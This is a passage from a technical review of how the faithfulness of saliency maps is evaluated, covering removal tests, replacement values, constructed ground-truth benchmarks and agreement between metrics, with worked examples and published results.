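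Researchers also run these tests on vision-language models, which take a picture as input and produce text. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 1,000 images from each of three datasets. They deleted or inserted 5%, 15% or 30% of the pixels and measured the probability the model assigned to its original answer, scaled so that a blank picture scores 0 and the intact picture scores 100. On the OpenPSG dataset, a transformer version of LRP ranked last on insertion at 5% of pixels and first at 30%.

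At 5%, all seven methods also scored below zero, meaning the model gave its answer a lower probability when shown only the pixels ranked most important than when shown none. The model was probably responding to a strange, almost empty picture, since it is unlikely that all seven methods had picked out evidence against the answer.

Researchers also remove different shares of the pixels. Most continue until none are left, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. Gevaert and colleagues stop at 15%. Some studies record the class probability, and others record the raw score before the network converts it into a probability. Tests with the same name can therefore be rather different. According to Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with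 Controlled Retained Information*, deletion, insertion and AOPC are also common for text, with words in place of pixels.

### How the replacement value picks the winner

Petsiuk and colleagues knew that the replacement value mattered. If they inserted an oval region on a plain canvas, the network might classify it as a balloon. They therefore began insertion with a blurred photograph, which has no sharp edges and which raised the scores of all methods. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good network could fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. These choices are sensible, but they mean that the two tests represent absent pixels differently.

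For example, the linear model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2$ outputs 5 at the input $(3, 1)$. Overwriting feature $i$ with the value $b_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. Each deletion score in the table is the average of the output after one removal and the output after both.

| Replacement values | Drop when $x_1$ goes | Drop when $x_2$ goes | Deletion score, $x_1$ first | Deletion score, $x_2$ first |
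|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (2.5, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.75 |

The gradient is $(1, 2)$ and ranks $x_2$ first. Gradient times input is $(3, 2)$ and ranks $x_1$ first. Gradient times input scores better when the replacement values are zeros, and the gradient scores better when they are $(2.5, 0)$. The model is very simple, no input is out of distribution for it, and both maps follow their formulas exactly. If 2.5 is a typical value of the first feature, an input of 3 is close to typical, so it makes sense that replacing it has little effect. If 0 means that the feature is absent, it makes sense that replacing 3 with 0 has a larger effect.

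Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove part of this in general. For any linear model, if removed pixels are set to zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank pixels in the best possible order for both deletion and insertion. If the researcher instead adds random noise to a pixel, the expected change in output depends only on the pixel's weight, so its value doesn't affect the best order, though it still affects its gradient times input score.

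They also tested more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, with over 2,000 validation images. They used 11 replacement values, including several constant colours, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. The deletion ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement value that, as they put it, a researcher could choose the value to favour a particular method. They found the same with a vision transformer. The insertion ranking was much steadier on the ResNet50 and somewhat less steady on the transformer.

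Earlier work had proposed fixing the instability by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 methods and 10 replacement values, and the ranking still changed with the replacement value. They suspect that the earlier work found a stable ranking because it tested only replacement values that remove little information.

Gevaert and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that different versions of a metric are largely redundant, and advised researchers to settle on one. They computed each metric on 256 ImageNet images, replacing pixels with a constant colour, a blur or random values, and found high rank correlations between the versions. For deletion with the most relevant pixels first, the correlation was 0.87 between constant and blur, 0.85 between constant and random, and 0.75 between blur and random. For insertion, constant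 and blur correlated at 0.89, but random values correlated with the other two at only 0.54 to 0.62. Tomsett and colleagues, however, had earlier found that the choice of replacement value matters greatly.

But these correlations don't show whether the ranking of methods stays the same when the replacement for removed pixels changes. Gevaert and colleagues computed them across images within each method, then averaged over the methods. A high value means that a method such as Grad-CAM tends to score well on the same images whether the replacement is a constant colour or a blur. Suppose that method A has deletion scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on three images and method B has 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If switching to a blur adds 0.2 to each of A's scores and leaves B's unchanged, the correlation within each method is 1, yet B goes from worse than A to better on every image.

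Differences in the images' starting scores probably also raise the correlations. Gevaert and colleagues average the raw class score without subtracting its starting value, so an image that starts with a very high score tends to keep a high average regardless of the map or replacement value. Their figures are therefore compatible with the shifting rankings that Picard and colleagues report.

### When the altered image is unlike the training data

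In the linear example, the replacement value only changed what the test measured. With a deep network, it can also make the result unreliable. A photograph with thousands of black dots is unlike anything in the training data (out of distribution). The output for "dog" may drop because the dots disrupt the network or because evidence for a dog is gone, and the deletion score doesn't distinguish the two.

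Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the altered images were. At each step, they computed the distance between the network's internal representation of the image and that of the closest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that were still familiar. This may explain why insertion rankings look stable. Every starting canvas is unfamiliar, so the method that most quickly makes the image look like a photograph may score highest whichever canvas is used, in which case the metric would be reliable but not valid.

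*Making Sense of Dependence* had already preferred deletion because it starts near the original image. The 80% figure needs some care, though, because the area under a curve accumulates wherever the output is high, which is when much of the evidence is present. The ranking of two methods depends on where their curves differ, which may be in a different part of the curves.

The usual replacement values also carry information. When Picard and colleagues tested the ResNet50 on images made only of replacement values, it confidently predicted a class for most of them. They also found a trade-off among the existing replacement values. Those that removed more information, as measured by the fall in the network's class scores, produced less familiar images.

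One could use a generative model to fill in the removed pixels with something natural. Picard and colleagues reject this with the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, but the generative model replaces the snow with more snow, so the score doesn't fall and the map wrongly appears unfaithful.

Their remedy is a separate replacement image for each network. They start from the average frequency content of the dataset and adjust the image until the activations in the layer before the output are as close to zero as possible. The network's prediction can then depend only on the constant terms of its last layer. This image removed more information than the usual replacement values while staying closer to the training data.

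Part of that success comes from the design, since the procedure directly minimises the activity that produces the class scores. The zero applies only to the complete replacement image, while most steps of a removal test use mixtures of the photograph and the replacement. The two measures also don't show whether the resulting ranking of methods is more correct. The proposal is more convincing as a definition of "absent" for a particular network than as a reason to trust the final score.

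### Retraining and better filling

In 2018, Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The researcher replaces the top-ranked pixels in every image in the dataset with the mean colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on such images, it should learn that mean-coloured pixels carry no information. If accuracy still falls, the missing pixels must have been informative. Several saliency methods did about as well as random rankings on this test, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026).

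Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison partly because it tests a different model. Suppose every dog photograph shows both a muzzle and a tail, and the original network uses only the muzzle. A faithful map highlights the muzzle. When the researcher erases the muzzle from every photograph and trains a new network on the results, that network learns to use the tail, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores poorly. ROAR measures which pixels are informative in the data, whereas a saliency map is supposed to show which pixels the original network used.

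The other reason is that the shape of the erased area can reveal the class. If a map of a handwritten 3 covers exactly the strokes, erasing them in grey leaves a grey 3, which the retrained network can recognize. Retraining was supposed to make the network ignore grey pixels, but here the network learns to use them, so a map may score worse the more closely it traces the object.

Replacing pixels with a fixed colour makes this leak easy, and later researchers used values that resemble the surrounding image. The best-known test of this kind is ROAD, short for "remove and debias". It estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. It skips the retraining, so it tests the original network. Schinagl and colleagues used ROAD as one of their additional checks.

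ROAD makes the edges of the erased area much harder to see, but it has the same problem that Petsiuk and colleagues found with blur. The pixels around a small patch often contain most of the information that was in it, so the network may lose very little. The husky example applies here too, because a patch of snow estimated from the snow around it will still look like snow.

Researchers working on text have used a different repair: they keep each word with a probability equal to its score, instead of deleting the top-ranked words. This avoids a hard cut-off between kept and removed words. Huang and Chan found that it also introduces a bias. A method that gives higher scores on average keeps more words, so it can look better just because the model receives more of the text. They rescale every map so that all methods keep the same expected number of words. Ordinary deletion doesn't have this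 bias, since it removes a fixed number of pixels whatever their scores.

### A case study in breast MRI

The study by Poolpol and colleagues shows these choices in a realistic application. They used a public set of 1,022 scans, each of one breast, labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". Their model was a transformer that processes a scan slice by slice, and they tested the maps on 116 scans. The model was mediocre, with 57% accuracy over the three classes, though it was better at identifying malignant cases.

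They compared seven saliency methods, with random scores as a control, and removed patches in steps of 5%. For the methods that produce a separate map for each class, they tried four kinds of removal. Black replacement and white replacement used values far outside the range of real scans, while minimum replacement used the darkest value in each image. Attention masking, which is possible only in transformers, stops the model from using the patch without inserting anything in its place. The table gives deletion scores for some of the methods, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine a transformer's attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

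| Method | Black | Minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black replacement, the test barely distinguished any method from random scores. The confidence intervals overlapped throughout, and HiResCAM came out slightly worse than the control. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this to the out-of-distribution input, which seems right, because if a few extremely dark patches ruin the prediction wherever they are, it makes no difference which patches are replaced. With attention masking, random removal did much less damage, and the better maps were clearly distinguishable from it.

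Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the kind of removal, but their results support a weaker claim. The same two methods led in all four columns, and although they changed places, their intervals overlapped each time. The gap between the methods' scores and random scores changed a great deal. The lower places are uncertain because the scores of another method, GMAR, under attention masking are about 0.41 in one table and about 0.45 in another. Poolpol and colleagues' result is milder than that of Picard and colleagues, but it comes from fewer methods, fewer replacement values and a much smaller set of images.

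A second pitfall is that deletion tests favor methods whose maps depend on the class, because the tests track the model's confidence in one class. Two of the seven methods use only the transformer's attention weights and return the same map for every class. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the other five methods' maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score under attention masking then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for random scores, while the two attention methods scored about 0.41.

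They infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from access to the class rather than from a better way of explaining. The averaging used absolute gradients, which may also have damaged the maps, and they don't claim that it is the best way to make the comparison. Still, a deletion test that ranks Grad-CAM above plain attention is comparing two methods that started with different information.

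A smaller pitfall is that insertion and deletion may favor different methods. Grad-CAM did best on insertion, but Gradient Attention Rollout had the lower deletion score over the first 30% of patches, although the intervals overlapped here too. Another is that maps may look equally convincing to a doctor even when the methods behind them score differently. Most of the class-specific maps for a malignant scan highlighted the lesion, yet those methods' scores over the test set differed considerably.

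Poolpol and colleagues recommend using attention masking for vision transformers, comparing class-specific methods separately from those that ignore the class, and measuring faithfulness before anyone interprets a map clinically. They favor masking partly because they argue that it removes a patch completely and partly because it produces wider gaps between methods. Wider gaps are welcome, because a metric that can't distinguish methods from random scores is useless, but they don't prove that the metric separates the methods for the right reason. A scan with half its patches missing may still be unfamiliar to a model trained only on complete scans, and Poolpol and colleagues did not measure how unfamiliar it was.

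## Can researchers build cases where the right answer is known?

Randomisation and removal tests don't need a correct saliency map. Researchers can also build cases where they know what the model relies on, and compare each saliency map with that ground truth. Some have controlled the training data so that a network has to use a particular object, and others have written a network's weights by hand. An easier substitute is to use regions that people marked on ordinary photographs, or mosaics made of several photographs. Each reference answer rests on an assumption, and the meaning of a bad score depends on whether that assumption holds.

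### Controlling the data

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a set of artificial tasks called SMERF. Each image is a black square of 64 by 64 pixels that can contain any of three white objects in random places: a letter, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box present or missing, which makes 12 combinations, or "buckets".

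The experimenter chooses a rule and labels the images by it. One simple rule gives label 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise, and the other sets the label by the letter alone. Five complex rules involve more than one object. One gives label 1 only if both boxes are present. In the other four, one box determines which of the remaining two objects sets the label. For example, if the large box is present, the label is 1 with the small box and 0 without it, but if the large box is missing, the label is 1 if the letter is B and 0 if it is A. Kim and colleagues had real cases in mind, such as a network that is supposed to find baseball bats but looks for a glove whenever there is a hitter in the picture.

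They trained a small convolutional network for each rule on 16,000 to 150,000 images, then tested it on new images from every bucket. Many buckets differ by only one object, so comparing them shows which objects change the prediction. Accuracy was 100% in every bucket for the simple rules and between 90% and 100% for the complex ones. In the worst bucket, the network mislabeled one image in ten, and the reference maps for those images may be wrong.

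This check also treats the whole object as the right answer, but a network could recognise the large box from one corner, or from the contrast between its edge and the black pixels next to it. A faithful map would then cover only the corner or extend past the edge, and the check would score it lower.

Kim and colleagues tested 15 saliency methods, counting variants, and none were removal-based. Their main metric is the share of a map's total score that falls on the relevant objects. A map passes if this share is above 0.5, and fails outright if the irrelevant objects get a larger share than the relevant ones. The large box covers 100 of 4,096 pixels, so a uniform map would give it a share of about 0.02.

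They also calculated intersection over union, a more common metric. It compares the relevant object with an equal number of the map's highest-scoring pixels, dividing the number of pixels in both regions by the number in either. This hides some mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' example, each pixel of the relevant object scores 1, each pixel of an irrelevant object scores 0.8 and the background scores almost nothing. The relevant object's share of the total score is 0.75 and the irrelevant object's is 0.24. Intersection over union is a perfect 1 for the relevant object and 0 for the irrelevant one, because the cut-off removes all of its pixels.

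On the simple rules, most methods passed on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. DeepLIFT with its Rescale rule was the only method to pass in every bucket that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. All methods gave the relevant object a smaller share when an irrelevant one appeared beside it, even though the rule had not changed.

The black background probably helped some of the methods that passed. As with the MNIST digits, gradient times input and integrated gradients from a black reference image give black pixels a score of 0, so unlike the plain gradient, they can't assign any of their score to the background. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's share in its worst bucket was far below 0.5, even on the simple rules.

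Scores on the complex rules were lower. No method reached an average of 0.5 on intersection over union. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT narrowly reached 0.5 on share of the score, while Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP fell further. Integrated gradients highlighted essentially every object whichever rule the network followed, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps. The networks for the complex rules were larger than those for the simple ones, which could explain some of the difference, but Kim and colleagues found the same drop with AlexNet and VGG16, two standard architectures that they used for both kinds of rule.

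### A ground truth still needs a definition

Some of the lowest scores came from the conditional rule described above, on images with the large box and the letter B but no small box. The label is 0 because the large box makes the label depend on the small box, which is missing. Changing the letter would not change the label, so the ground-truth map highlights only the large box. Of the 15 methods, 13 scored worse on this group of images than on any other, and most of them gave the letter more attribution than the box.

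But exact Shapley values would not give the letter a score of 0 either. Let $u$ be the network's output for label 1 on a blank image. With the letter alone the output is 1, with the box alone it is 0, and with both it is 0. If the letter enters first, it changes the output from $u$ to 1, and if it enters after the box, it changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_{\text{letter}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-u), \qquad \phi_{\text{box}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1+u).$$

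If signs are ignored, the box's share is $(1+u)/2$. The network's output on a blank image, $u$, could be anything from 0 to 1, because the rule has no label for a blank image and the network never saw one in training. If $u$ is 0, the box's share is 0.5, which is not enough to pass. The ground truth in SMERF concerns which objects matter in the image as it stands, while Shapley values also count what the letter does when the box is absent. This difference in definition can explain only part of the failure, since most of the actual maps did worse than 0.5.

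In 2019, Yang and Kim avoided the need for an exact reference map. According to *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026), a review of tests with known answers, they pasted objects such as dogs into scenes such as bedrooms, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The region with the dog should score higher in the object network's maps than in the scene network's maps. They also compared the scene network's maps with and without the pasted object, and expected the region to score lower when the object covered it. These tests use natural pictures. They assume only that a region matters more in one case than in another, so a map can do well even if it highlights the wrong part of the dog.

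### Writing the network by hand

Training always leaves some doubt about what a network has learned. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) removed that doubt in *XAI-Units* by setting the weights of small networks by hand. They compare these networks to unit tests in software, which are short programs that each check one behaviour. Each network computes its function without error and comes with matching artificial data.

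One of these tests involves features that cancel each other. Lee and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that treats a normal temperature as a good sign unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Their network receives ten numbers and ten switches, and each switch can cancel the contribution of its paired number.

Suppose a number would add 3 to the output, but its switch cancels it. Lee and colleagues obtain the reference scores by setting the features to 0 one after the other. They set the switch to 0 first, which raises the output by 3, so the switch gets a score of −3. Setting the number to 0 then lowers the output by 3, so the number gets a score of 3. If they had started with the number, the output would not have changed at either step, and both scores would be 0. They start with the number in another test of the same package, where a switch changes the weight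 of a number.

They also trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers on the same data. The table gives the mean squared difference from the reference scores, averaged over five runs, so lower is better.

| Method | Hand-written network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME with a sparse (lasso) fit | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
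| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| LIME with a plain linear fit | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input all make the same error on the hand-written network. The conflict pushes the gradients of its hidden units to zero, so both features get a score of 0. Lee and colleagues regard this as a limitation of gradient-based methods, but these scores match the reference answer for the other order of removal.

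Shapley values average over both orders and give 1.5 and −1.5 in the example. They miss the chosen reference by half as much as the zeros do, so their squared error is a quarter as large. A quarter of 0.175 is 0.044, not far from the 0.055 that Lee and colleagues measured. If Lee and colleagues had started with the number, the zeros would have matched the reference exactly and the Shapley values would have been wrong. Knowing every weight of the network doesn't determine which order to use, because that depends on what the scores should mean.

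KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values as the method in the first row, but its error is more than eight times as large. Too small a sample is a more likely cause than the one Lee and colleagues suggest, which is that methods based on a linear fit struggle with non-linear models. Their explanation can't be the whole reason here, because KernelSHAP's fit returns the exact Shapley values when it covers every set of features. With twenty features, there are about a million such sets to cover.

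Hand-written networks are very good at exposing bugs. In another unit test, some features have no effect on the class probabilities, so DeepLIFT should give them a score of 0. The version in Captum, a popular software library, had an error of about 63, which nobody would have noticed on a photograph. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and when they corrected this, the error fell to 0.

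### When several maps are defensible

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, trained small convolutional networks and transformers on logical formulas. Some inputs feed into AND, OR and XOR gates (XOR here is true when exactly one input is true), and others have no effect on the output. Each dataset has only 256 to 65,536 possible combinations of input values, so the researchers could generate every combination and work out every set of inputs that is enough to derive the answer.

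Often there is more than one such set. If an OR gate has two true inputs, either one alone makes the output true. The dog detector $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ is such a gate, so a map that highlights the muzzle, the tail or both is defensible. An AND gate with two false inputs is ambiguous in the same way, since either one alone makes the output false. Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore check whether the inputs in at least one sufficient set score as high as the inputs that have no effect, rather than comparing the map with a single correct one.

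This criterion suits the task but is loose for any particular network, which may use only some of the useful inputs. If a network had learned to use only the muzzle, a map that highlighted only the tail would still pass. The test can show that a method ranks useless inputs above useful ones, but it can't confirm that a map is faithful. Schwenke and Atzmueller also report that the order of the scores in a map can carry information about the class, a leak similar to the one in ROAR, where the shape of the erased area revealed the digit.

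### Regions marked by people

Researchers lose most of this control with large networks and natural photographs, so many compare maps with human annotations instead. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) brings together eight datasets with about 56,000 images. Five annotators drew the regions they considered relevant for telling men from women and natural scenes from urban ones. For lung scans, the reference is a region on which at least half of the radiologists agreed. For X-rays of luggage, it is a box around the prohibited item, and for pets and everyday objects, it is the outline of the animal or object.

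Zhang and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on each dataset and compared six saliency methods. They measured overlap with the marked region (intersection over union) and the "pointing game", the share of images where the highest-scoring pixel lies in that region. With ResNet-18, RISE had the best overlap on five of the eight datasets. The best overlap on each dataset ranged from 0.12 for pancreatic tumours to 0.54 for everyday objects.

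These regions, like the box around the butterfly, mark the object whether or not the network used it. A faithful map of a network that relies only on the background gets 0 on both metrics, while a procedure that ignored the network and copied the annotation would get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues call this agreement "alignment" and measure faithfulness separately, with the insertion score. Yet they also take occlusion's low overlap on one dataset as a sign that it is worse at finding the regions that matter for the prediction, which overlap with the annotations can't show.

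In Zhang and colleagues' pancreas data, the 281 scans with tumours came from one collection and the 80 healthy scans from another, which they acknowledge may have introduced a bias. A network could tell the collections apart by traces of the scanner or processing, without using the tumours. The low overlap between the maps and the tumours could mean that the maps are poor, that the tumours are too small for much overlap, or that the maps are faithful to a network that relies on something other than the tumours.

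An experiment in XAI-Units deliberately produces the same effect. Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds, then produced maps with three saliency methods. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, about 95% of the maps' total score lay on the shape. When particular shapes tended to appear on particular backgrounds, the figure fell to about half. Lee and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to rely on the background. If so, the second set of maps correctly highlights it, and a benchmark based on the shapes would penalise those maps.

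The score also depends on the threshold that turns a map into a region. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels, and a map gives 0.9 to half of them, 0.5 to the other half and 0.4 to 100 pixels beside the object. With a threshold of 0.6, only 50 pixels remain and the intersection over union is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.45, the region matches the object and the score is 1. With a threshold of 0.3, the region has 200 pixels and the score falls back to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues use a threshold but do not state its value. Kim and colleagues keep as many pixels as the object contains, which is a sensible convention, but it uses the annotation to set the size of the region that is then compared with that annotation.

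### Mosaics

Mosaics avoid both the drawing and the threshold. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) extended a test by Arias-Duart and colleagues that arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid. Two show the class in question, such as a tabby cat, and two show other classes, such as a sports car. The map for "tabby" should put its positive scores on the cat pictures.

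Fresz and colleagues treat the scores like the output of a classifier. Positive scores on the cat pictures are true positives (TP) and those on the other pictures are false positives (FP). Negative scores are false negatives (FN) on the cat pictures and true negatives (TN) on the others. This gives the usual measures, such as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}.$$

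If a map has positive scores of 6 on the cats and 2 on the cars, and negative scores of size 1 on the cats and 3 on the cars, its precision is 0.75 and its specificity is 0.6. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so precision is the only one of these measures that applies to it.

Anyone can build mosaics from their own photographs without retraining the network. The background also counts as part of the photograph, so a map that highlights the leaf under a butterfly gets full credit. But a map gets the same score whether it highlights the butterfly, the leaf, or an irrelevant corner of the same photograph.

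The metric also assumes that evidence for a class occurs mainly in pictures of that class. This is reasonable for cats and sports cars, but one of Fresz and colleagues' datasets pairs two similar breeds, the Bernese mountain dog and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. If the network takes a patch of black, white and brown fur as evidence for either breed, a faithful map for "Bernese" will highlight some of the fur in pictures of the other breed, and the metric will count this as an error. Rao and colleagues solved this problem by changing the classifier so that each output can use only one of the photographs. Any importance a map assigns to the other photographs is then certainly wrong, but the network being tested is not quite the one people use.

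### From small networks to large ones

Most people who want a saliency map have a large network trained on photographs, scans or text, and they may learn little about it from results on letters and boxes. Kim and colleagues argue that a score on their tasks is roughly an upper bound, because a method that can't find a white box on a black background is unlikely to do better in a cluttered scene. Their results with baseball stadiums are consistent with this.

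The results from XAI-Units differed between hand-written and trained networks. In a test with cancelling features, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had about three times as much error on the hand-written network as on the trained one, where they did as well as sampled Shapley values. In a test with an OR gate, gradient times input had an error of 3.29 on the hand-written network and 0.07 on the trained one. Lee and colleagues speculate that a trained network spreads a conflict over many units, so the gradient seldom vanishes completely. The trained networks had not learned all the functions perfectly, so the reference answers are less certain. Still, failing on a simple network evidently doesn't imply failing on a trained one.

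Researchers can also plant a known behaviour in a larger model. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a billion parameters to reply with one fixed Chinese character whenever the word "bumfuzzle" appeared in the prompt. They made two versions, and trained the second so aggressively that its accuracy on a set of maths problems was only 8%. Five saliency methods ranked in the same order on both versions, with single-word removal first and integrated gradients last, but their scores were very different. Single-word removal gave "bumfuzzle" a score of 1.00, the best possible, in the second version and only 0.08 in the first. Single-word removal also had an advantage in this test, because a trigger word is by definition a word whose removal changes the reply.

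Miró-Nicolau and colleagues review 16 image tests with known or partly known answers, including SMERF, the pasted objects and the mosaics. The top-ranked saliency method varies from test to test, and they infer from this that performance depends heavily on the model and the dataset. They may be right, but the tests also differ in how they define and score a correct map, and in which methods they include. Of the 32 explanation methods in the review, 13 appear in only one test, so they could not have ranked first in any other.

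They also found that 11 of the 16 tests are tied to their own images, so users can't repeat them on the kind of data they work with. One of these, by Hesse and colleagues, at least takes its reference answers from the trained network. The researchers remove a beak or a wing from a computer-generated bird and record how much the output changes. This measures what the network does, but it uses the same definition as the single-removal test, in which a muzzle and a tail both get 0 if either alone is enough.

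Tomsett and colleagues say that their own early attempt to use known answers did not predict results on realistic models. A good score on a constructed case is therefore a weak reason to choose a method for a large network. A bad score is more useful, but only if researchers find out whether the method, its code or the definition of the correct map caused it.

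## Do the evaluation metrics agree with one another?

Researchers who have no ground truth for their network often compute several faithfulness metrics and choose a saliency method that does well on most of them. This helps only if the metrics measure the same thing, in which case they should rank the methods in roughly the same order. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested for this agreement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*.

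### One network and 10,000 images

They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. The network classified 86% of the 10,000 test images correctly. For each test image, they made maps with four methods: the size of the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to LRP that gives no negative scores. They added an edge detector as a control.

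Two of the three metrics Tomsett and colleagues used were versions of AOPC, which overwrote up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most relevant or the least relevant. The third overwrites one pixel at a time, restoring each before moving to the next, and correlates the fall in output with the pixel's score. Its inventors called it "faithfulness", but "single-pixel correlation" is less confusing. To save time, Tomsett and colleagues computed it from the same 100 randomly chosen positions in every image. They ran all three metrics with two replacement values, the dataset mean and random colours.

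When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input did best with the mean as the replacement value, and DeepSHAP did best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the ranking reversed. With either replacement value, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, DeepSHAP came third and gradient times input came last. A developer who used only the second test might therefore have chosen the edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. On the single-pixel correlation, every method averaged close to 0, and the edge detector was lowest.

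Tomsett and colleagues found two causes for the reversal. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to large areas of even colour, such as sky. Overwriting part of the sky with the mean colour removes little information, so the output stays high when the least relevant pixels are overwritten first. Overwriting the pixels along an edge changes the edge's contrast but doesn't remove it, so these two methods do badly when the most relevant pixels are overwritten first.

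The other cause is the negative scores that gradient times input and DeepSHAP give to pixels that count against the class. Removal in least-relevant-first order begins with these pixels, so the output should rise if the maps are right. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its output there could hardly rise. Both methods did worse than a random order on the full test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80%.

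The small number of removed pixels probably contributed to the disagreement too. One metric tested only the top tenth of each map's ranking and the other only the bottom tenth, and a map can be accurate at just one end.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Those rankings are averages over all the images. Someone who wants to explain a single prediction needs to know whether the ranking is the same from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for how well several raters agree. Here each image counts as a rater, and its ratings are the ranks that the metric gives the saliency methods on that image:

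$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ is the squared difference between the ranks of one method on two images, averaged over all methods and all pairs of images. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the same average over all pairs of ranks, whichever methods they belong to. With three methods and three images, the ranks are three 1s, three 2s and three 3s, so $D_e$ is 1.5. The table shows how alpha changes when the third image's ranking differs from that of the other two.

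| Images 1 and 2, best to worst | Image 3, best to worst | Observed disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B, C | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, C | A, C, B | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| A, B, C | C, A, B | 1.33 | 0.11 |
| A, B, C | C, B, A | 1.78 | −0.19 |

With thousands of images and no ties, alpha almost equals the average rank correlation between two images' rankings of the methods. For five methods, an alpha of 0.5 means that two images' rankings typically differ about as much as the order A, B, C, D, E differs from C, B, A, E, D.

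Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as a sign of unreliability. The highest alpha Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48. The table gives their results, with 100 pixels removed for the two versions of AOPC.

| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
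| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Even the alpha of 0.48 depends partly on including the edge detector as a control. It ranked low on most images when the most relevant pixels were removed first, which increased the agreement. Without it, alpha was 0.37.

A low alpha doesn't mean that the average ranking is unstable. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result from psychological testing, estimates the reliability of an average over $n$ raters as

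$$\frac{n\alpha}{1 + (n-1)\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.04$, the lowest value in the table, and $n = 10{,}000$, this is above 0.99. Another 10,000 images of the same kind would therefore give almost the same average ranking, although the ranking on any one image is close to random. This calculation supports Tomsett and colleagues' conclusion that average scores are a poor guide to which method will do best on a future image.

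Whether the metrics are at fault is less clear. Tomsett and colleagues argue that a valid metric must be reliable, but that principle applies to repeated measurements of the same thing, not to measurements of different images. In the dog detector $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, gradient times input and integrated gradients give the same scores at $(0.3, 0.3)$ and different scores at $(1, 1)$. If the most faithful method varies from image to image, even a perfect metric will have a low alpha.

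### Correlations between metrics

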